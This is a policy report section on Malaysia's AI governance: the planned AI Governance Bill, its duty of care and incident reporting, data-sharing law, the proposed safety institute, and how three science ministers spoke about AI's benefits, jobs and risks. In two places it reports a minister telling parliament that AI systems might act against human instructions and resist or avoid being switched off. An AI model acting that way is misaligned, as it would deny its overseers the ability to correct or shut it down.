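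### Risk management, cybersecurity and data sharing

MOSTI planned to develop an AI risk management system, promote it, and later make it part of partnerships between government and business. The roadmap's target is simply "Risk Management System", which could mean software, a manual or a set of rules. Something of the kind was needed, since 49.6% of the survey's respondents had no risk management and cybersecurity policy for AI.

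MOSTI does not seem to have announced a finished system. The closest equivalent is the MY-AI Standards, which the government launched in early 2026, after the roadmap ended. The press release *MY-AI Standards to Anchor Trusted AI Development and Address Deepfake Risks* (2026) called them a "trust infrastructure". Gobind told parliament in October 2026 that the standards platform, the AICE and the planned safety institute would provide guidance and safety testing to support the future law, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*.

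For cybersecurity, the roadmap called for four workshops and two monitoring studies, and for every ministry and agency to adopt security policies for AI. The 63% completion figure does not show how many agencies complied. Parliament passed the Cyber Security Act and amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act in 2024. LHAG regarded both as first steps towards regulation that could make consumers trust AI.

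The targets for data were more ambitious. All ministries and agencies were to share data with one another, the amount of useful public data was to double, and Malaysia was to reach the top 40 of the Global Open Data Index. Officials would write guidelines for classifying data, since an agency cannot safely share a file without knowing how sensitive it is.

The Asia Society found several practical obstacles. At a 2019 meeting with MDEC, 29 agencies raised concerns about the security of cloud services and how to classify data stored on them. The government's chief security office published classification guidance in 2021, but people the Asia Society consulted said private companies were doing more than public bodies to move the work forward. Many agencies had no integrated database, and some charged other agencies for data.

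The government later went beyond guidelines with the Data Sharing Act 2025, which now governs the exchange of data between federal agencies. It was already planning a national data commission when it launched the AIGE in September 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia launches national guidlines on AI governance, ethnics*. Nearly two years later, a new digital strategy still listed making the commission operational as a goal, according to MLex's *Malaysia launches AI-focused digital strategy through 2030* (2026).

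### The AI Governance Bill

The roadmap called for a review of existing laws but not for a separate AI act. The Ministry of Digital is now drafting one, the AI Governance Bill, and has repeatedly missed the expected dates. Early in 2026 the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia expected the cabinet to consider the proposals in June (*Regional Round-Up*, 2026). NAIO published a consultation paper on 10 July and gave the public three weeks to reply. In July the government aimed to finish drafting by the end of the year, GovInsider reported. In September Gobind expected to table the bill by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026). The ministry had not tabled it by late November.

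According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the consultation paper combined nationwide principles, stricter duties for riskier systems, and a central AI authority that would work with existing sector regulators. AmCham Malaysia's *Public Consultation Paper issued for Proposed Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Bill* (2026) also listed a sandbox, or supervised setting for trying out AI. The central authority resembles the AI-CIU, except that it would have a basis in law.

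The law would apply to developers, organisations that deploy AI and everyone else involved in a system's life cycle. According to W.Media's *Malaysia to enact AI law* (2026), the law would cover any AI designed, developed or used in Malaysia, even if it ran on computers abroad, and would exempt only personal use and national security. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that it would include AI embedded in other products as well as stand-alone systems.

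The bill's central obligation would be a statutory duty of care, which would legally require those who develop or deploy AI to manage risks and prevent harm. Deputy Digital Minister Wilson Ugak Kumbong announced this in parliament, according to The Sun's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026). In February he had also promised risk assessments, transparency requirements and audits, according to The Sun's *AI governance bill mandates risk management and accountability* (2026). Gobind said in Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026) that a person or organisation would always be answerable for harm from an AI system.

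High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). If the final law classes loan scoring as high-risk, the bank in the earlier example would have to test its system and keep it under human oversight, which the AIGE only recommends. The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) reported that developers of chatbots for children would have to filter harmful content and assess risks regularly.

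The government also wants the bill to address risks that the 2021 roadmap hardly touched. In October 2026 Gobind, citing reports by the US company Anthropic, told parliament that AI systems might act against human instructions and avoid being switched off. He also pointed to impersonation and to false information that is hard to trace to anyone.

Incident reporting is meant to reveal such problems early. In Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), Gobind said that under the bill the government would collect reports of AI incidents, look for patterns and change the safeguards as needed. The Health Ministry would help with cases involving mental health, and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry with those involving social protection. The government is also considering crisis protocols, including for children who become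 emotionally dependent on AI companions.

Using existing regulators would bring in people who know each industry and, in Gobind's view, avoid overlapping functions. The consultancy Access Partnership warned that it could also make obligations inconsistent across industries. That would bring back part of the problem strategy 1 was meant to solve, unless the central authority had the power to settle differences between regulators.

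The planned Malaysia AI Safety Institute, or MY-AISafe, would give those regulators technical help. It would research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for different sectors. The government introduced it in July 2026 at the launch of AI Malaysia, but on 24 November Gobind told parliament that it was still under development. The institute is meant to advise, so companies would have to act on its findings only if the new law let a regulator enforce them.

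## What the three ministers said about AI's opportunities and risks

Khairy, Adham and Chang all spoke of AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Only Chang is on record as warning about its misuse, and only he discussed a law.

| | Khairy (2020–2021) | Adham (2021–2022) | Chang (since December 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Less dependence on foreign technology and labour | The same, plus economic resilience and food security | Productivity, growth and a top-20 AI economy |
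| Jobs | Old jobs go, new digital ones come | Robots reduce the need for low-skilled labour | Fewer workers in some industries, more skilled jobs |
| Misuse | No known warning | No known warning | Misinformation, especially in elections |
| Regulation | No known statement | A passing mention of responsible AI | A possible bill in 2023, then guidelines first |

### Khairy and the High-Tech Nation Council

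Khairy launched the national science policy on 8 December 2020, the month the roadmap's drafting team was due to start work. He said Malaysia should change from a user of technology into a developer of it, according to MIDA's *New policy to transform Malaysia from user to developer of technologies* (2020). Half of the research and development allocation would go to experimental development, the stage at which researchers turn findings into products. Malaysia had risen to 33rd of 131 countries in the Global Innovation Index, but Khairy was dissatisfied because the country produced little innovation for the money it put in. Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines did better on that measure.

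On 17 December Khairy chaired the first meeting of the High-Tech Nation Council, which was to set the direction for new technologies. He wrote in Digital News Asia's *Malaysia’s High-Tech Nation Council Will Champion Upcoming Technologies* (2020) that ministries and agencies had been running many of their programmes "in silos", and that the council would make them part of a coherent whole. The council reported to the National Science Council under the prime minister, whereas the AI-CIU would have answered only to the science minister.

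AI took up little of the meeting. MOSTI presented nine technology roadmaps, one of them on AI, and other bodies presented papers on precision medicine, water and motorcycle safety. Khairy promised all nine roadmaps by the middle of 2021, both in the article and in the signed Malay version, MOSTI's *Majlis High Tech Nation Ketengahkan Teknologi Masa Hadapan*. The AI roadmap came out more than a year after that date.

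Khairy cited the robots MOSTI had introduced in hospitals with the Health Ministry, and the robots, drones and AI it was bringing to plantations with FELDA, the state land development agency. Because of COVID-19, he had also asked for ideas that would reduce physical contact, which led to proposals for self-driving floor scrubbers and robots that carry goods.

Khairy does not appear to have said anything in office about AI being misused, biased or unsafe. His closest remark was about disappearing jobs, and he made it while promoting automation.

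### Adham on resilience, farming and robots

In his foreword to the roadmap, Adham wrote that the pandemic had pushed organisations to innovate and made society more reliant on technology. He expected AI to strengthen the economy's resilience, keep Malaysia competitive and improve people's lives, and he named no risks. In a second foreword, Siti Hamisah Tapsir, the ministry's secretary-general and most senior civil servant, called for "responsible AI design" and wrote that Malaysia did not want just to use and adopt technology.

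Adham's other known speeches on AI were also about its benefits. In May 2022 he said AI and internet-connected devices could improve food security, and promised farmers help using them, according to The Star's *Use IoT and AI to improve food security in Malaysia* (2022). Khairy had made a similar argument two years earlier, when he feared that the pandemic would interrupt food imports.

At the roadmap's launch, Adham repeated the aim of moving from user to developer, in almost the same terms Khairy had used 20 months earlier. He said the five roadmaps would attract investment and let companies make high-value products for domestic and foreign markets, according to MOSTI. He singled out advanced materials as especially important because of climate change, Malay Mail reported.

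Adham did mention "the principles of responsible AI" in that speech, according to Bernama. But the sentence closely follows the press release's one-line description of the AI roadmap, so it shows that he summarised the document and is little evidence of what he thought of the risks.

### Chang's case for guidelines before law

Chang took his earliest known and firmest position on regulation in a July 2023 interview with The Star. He suggested laws requiring openness about the source of information, with "severe penalties" for people who used AI to spread falsehoods, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Govt mulling laws to regulate AI* (2023). He wanted material from generative AI to be labelled "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", and said an AI act should also cover privacy, accountability and cybersecurity.

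Malay Mail (2023) reported that MOSTI was preparing a bill, but The Malaysian Insight reported that the ministry was only considering whether to lead the drafting. The second account was probably more accurate, because in October MOSTI was still examining whether Malaysia needed an act.

Chang gave that update in a Facebook post after a question in parliament about monitoring AI. Bernama's *Mosti Developing Code Of Ethics, Governance For AI* (2023) reported that a code of ethics would be ready by 2024 and would form the basis of regulation. Chang argued that technical standards and legislation complement each other, and that relying on law alone would slow innovation. MIMOS, a research agency under MOSTI, chaired the committee working on national AI standards.

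When the government launched the AIGE guidelines in September 2024, Chang said he wanted industry to treat them as a reference and a discipline before any new law. He hoped parliament would eventually legislate parts of them. He said in The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024) that existing laws were adequate for now, but AI was advancing so fast that companies needed a common reference.

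By May 2025 Chang still had no timetable for an AI law, although one remained "our eventual goal". Until then, the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code applied, and the companies MOSTI had consulted had all agreed to follow the guidelines, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No plans yet for law on misuse of AI, says minister* (2025). Chang's reported remarks in September 2024 and May 2025 don't mention the labels or severe penalties he had wanted in 2023.

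There is a reasonable case for starting with guidelines. A detailed law written in 2023 might have become outdated quickly. MOSTI (2024) encouraged each industry to write its own version of the guidelines because the ministry thought monitoring worked best when it suited the sector. A government can also use voluntary rules to learn which duties are practical before making them compulsory.

The claim that existing laws were adequate is weaker. Prosecutors may be able to use the two acts Chang named to charge someone who commits fraud or spreads illegal content with AI, but the acts offer little help to a loan applicant whom a bank's software has scored unfairly. The companies' agreement was also a weak safeguard, since Chang did not explain how MOSTI would check that they kept to it.

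### Misinformation, scams and the long term

Chang discussed misinformation more than any other harm. In the July 2023 interview he wanted social media companies to do more to find and remove false content, and the public to learn to recognise material made with AI. At the AIGE launch he said more generally that such sophisticated technology brought risks and a great responsibility to use it fairly. In his preface to MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, he hoped the guidelines would build trust and reduce ethical risk while speeding up adoption and making the country more competitive.

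A longer list of harms appears in *Navigating the Future*, an unsigned MOSTI article that Malaysiakini published in May 2024. It warned of surveillance by facial recognition, biased credit scoring and hiring, and misinformation campaigns. China Daily attributed the misinformation warning to Chang and quoted him in sentences that match the article word for word. However, the article described a threat to "public discourse and democracy", while China Daily wrote "public discourse and political stability". Chang may well have approved the text, but it is better evidence of the ministry's position than of his own thinking.

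The warning about scams in coverage of Chang's May 2025 remarks came from Ahmad Sazilee Abdul Khairi, deputy head of the National Anti-Financial Crime Centre, not from Chang. Ahmad Sazilee had said that scammers were making large profits with AI, and reporters presented Chang's comments on the law in the context of that concern.

Chang came closest to discussing long-term risk in an essay for Solidaritas. A note at the end identifies him as the author. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it in late 2024, since it mentions the AIGE's launch "in September" and money from the 2025 budget. He wrote that humanity might be at a "hinge of history", a phrase some philosophers use for a time when decisions have unusually lasting effects. He warned that choices about AI, climate change and biotechnology "could lock in values & fates for the next century", while most ordinary Malaysians had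 little say in them. He described MOSTI's task as looking after the "promise and perils" of technology for Malaysians "living and yet unborn".

He warned about human choices that later generations cannot reverse. He did not suggest that AI systems might escape human control. The rest of the essay is mostly about chips, energy, start-ups and research funding. The AI governance measures he listed (the NBAIC, a sandbox and the standards committee) already existed. He did propose planning further ahead than the usual five to ten years, and wrote that no single minister or government could complete the ministry's vision.

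Chang does not seem to have spoken publicly about loss of control, though MOSTI's publications touched on it. The ministry's May 2024 article ended with the question of how AI could remain "a servant to humanity". The AIGE devotes a page to a quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls for a plan to ensure that AI "does what we want".

### A top-20 AI economy

Chang's economic forecasts varied widely. In the Solidaritas essay, he cited the consultancy Kearney's prediction that AI-related investment in Malaysia would reach RM492 billion by 2030. The AIGE also cites Kearney, but for a US$115 billion contribution to GDP. The two amounts are the same at about RM4.3 to the dollar, so Chang probably mistook an estimate of output for one of investment.

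In August 2025 Chang gave a figure only an eighth as large. He called AI "a national necessity" and said Malaysia aimed to be among the world's top 20 AI economies by 2030, with AI contributing more than RM60 billion to GDP (Bernama, *Malaysia Aims To Be In Top 20 AI Economies By 2030*, 2025). Bernama didn't specify whether the RM60 billion was an annual amount or a total. A total is plausible, since the annual gains the National AI Office later forecast would add up to that amount in three to five years.

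The ranking is harder to assess because Chang named no index. Malaysia was already 24th on the Oxford Insights measure of government readiness. Chang also said the country would reach both goals through the 2021–2025 roadmap, which had only four months left.

The results he reported came from the National Technology and Innovation Sandbox, which MOSTI had run since Khairy's time to help companies test new products. Since 2020, it had supported more than 220 projects, brought 77 technologies to market and generated RM157 million in value. These figures cover all kinds of technology, not just AI, and the value is about 0.26% of the RM60 billion that Chang hoped AI would add.

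A year later Chang was still calling for the change that Khairy had wanted. On 18 August 2026 he said that Malaysia must go beyond adopting AI and responsibly develop solutions with a global impact, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia must go beyond mere AI adoption, develop technological solutions* (2026). He pointed to more than RM140 billion of investment in data centres and cloud services that the government approved between 2021 and 2025. This investment is weak evidence that Malaysia is becoming a developer of AI, because data centres can run foreign companies' models for customers abroad as well as supply Malaysian developers with computing power.

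Three weeks later, and nearly six years after Khairy's speech, Anwar told young scientists that Malaysia must stop being a "perpetual user" of other people's technology, as The Star's *Don’t just use technology, create it, Anwar tells young scientists* (2026) reported. The aim has remained through two changes of science minister and two of prime minister, which suggests that it is more the ministry's standing policy than any one politician's. Its repetition also suggests that the government does not think Malaysia has achieved it.

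### Jobs

Khairy and Adham treated replacing workers as one of automation's benefits. In June 2020 Khairy announced a pilot programme to use robots in industries that relied on cheap foreign labour, starting with manufacturing. "Old jobs will disappear", he said in Selangor Journal's *Mosti to embark on pilot programme to use robotic technology soon* (2020), and new ones involving digital technology would take their place. Two years later Adham wanted 195 robots for every 10,000 workers by 2030, up from 55, according to Bernama's *MOSTI targets ratio of 195 robots to 10,000 workers by 2030* (2022).

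Replacing foreign workers was easier to defend than replacing Malaysians. Generative AI can also do office work, so Chang had to reassure a wider group of people. In August 2023 he told workers not to fear an AI "takeover" and promised new opportunities, especially for those with technical skills (McIntyre, *Tech still needs humans*, 2023). In March 2024 he accepted that automation might reduce the number of workers but expected demand for new skills to make up for it (Asia News Network, *‘Automation to create new jobs’*, 2024). He told Lumi News (2024) that people who expected AI to take their jobs were "right and wrong", since it was taking over some labour-intensive work.

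The AIGE cites a similar forecast that AI would eliminate 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025 and create 97 million. Even with a net gain, the people who lose the old jobs may not be able to do the new ones.

Gobind was more specific, saying in February 2025 that AI was likely to affect about 650,000 Malaysian jobs within three to five years, according to Sin Chew Daily's *650,000 jobs likely affected by AI in next three to five years* (2025). He did not expect all of them to disappear, and his ministry was working with the Human Resources Ministry on moving people into other sectors. Bernama reported that Anwar had told the Ministry of Digital to study AI's effect on jobs, which helps explain why Gobind gave the figure.

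### ChatGPT, the ministers and the Ministry of Digital

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days after Adham left office and three days before Chang took over. This timing makes it hard to tell whether the ministry's leaders spoke differently about AI because of the new minister or the new technology.

The harms Chang named suggest that he said more about AI's risks than Khairy and Adham partly because the technology had changed. Labels for AI-made content and fears of AI-written election lies were responses to the new generation of tools. However, the later release of ChatGPT does not fully explain why the other two said so little, because the roadmap's principles already covered privacy and fairness, and either minister could have discussed them at length.

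The occasion also affected what the ministers said. Six days before his interview on regulation, Chang opened an industry conference on AI and robotics, where the reported message was about higher productivity and lower costs (Ahmad Rodzi, 2023, *Teknologi AI, robotik mampu bantu tingkat ekonomi negara*). He mostly discussed regulation when journalists or members of parliament asked about it. Khairy and Adham probably got fewer such questions before chatbots became popular. The Solidaritas essay is the best evidence that Chang himself differed from the other two, because he raised the long-term stakes there without an obvious prompt.

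The division of work between ministries explains less about 2023 than about later years. Chang had already moved from proposing a bill to studying whether one was needed by October 2023, two months before Anwar created a separate Ministry of Digital. But by May 2025, the National AI Office under Gobind was responsible for preparing a regulatory framework, so Chang's remark that there were no plans yet for a law was a poor guide to what the government would do. The office published its consultation paper 14 months later.

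Since then Gobind has been the government's main voice on AI's dangers. In September 2026 he said Malaysia was "aggressively" strengthening its regulations and building enforcement agencies to keep up with AI, including smart glasses (The Star, *Ramping up regulations on AI tech*, 2026). In October he told parliament that AI systems might resist being switched off. Chang may share that concern, but questions about AI safety now go to another minister.
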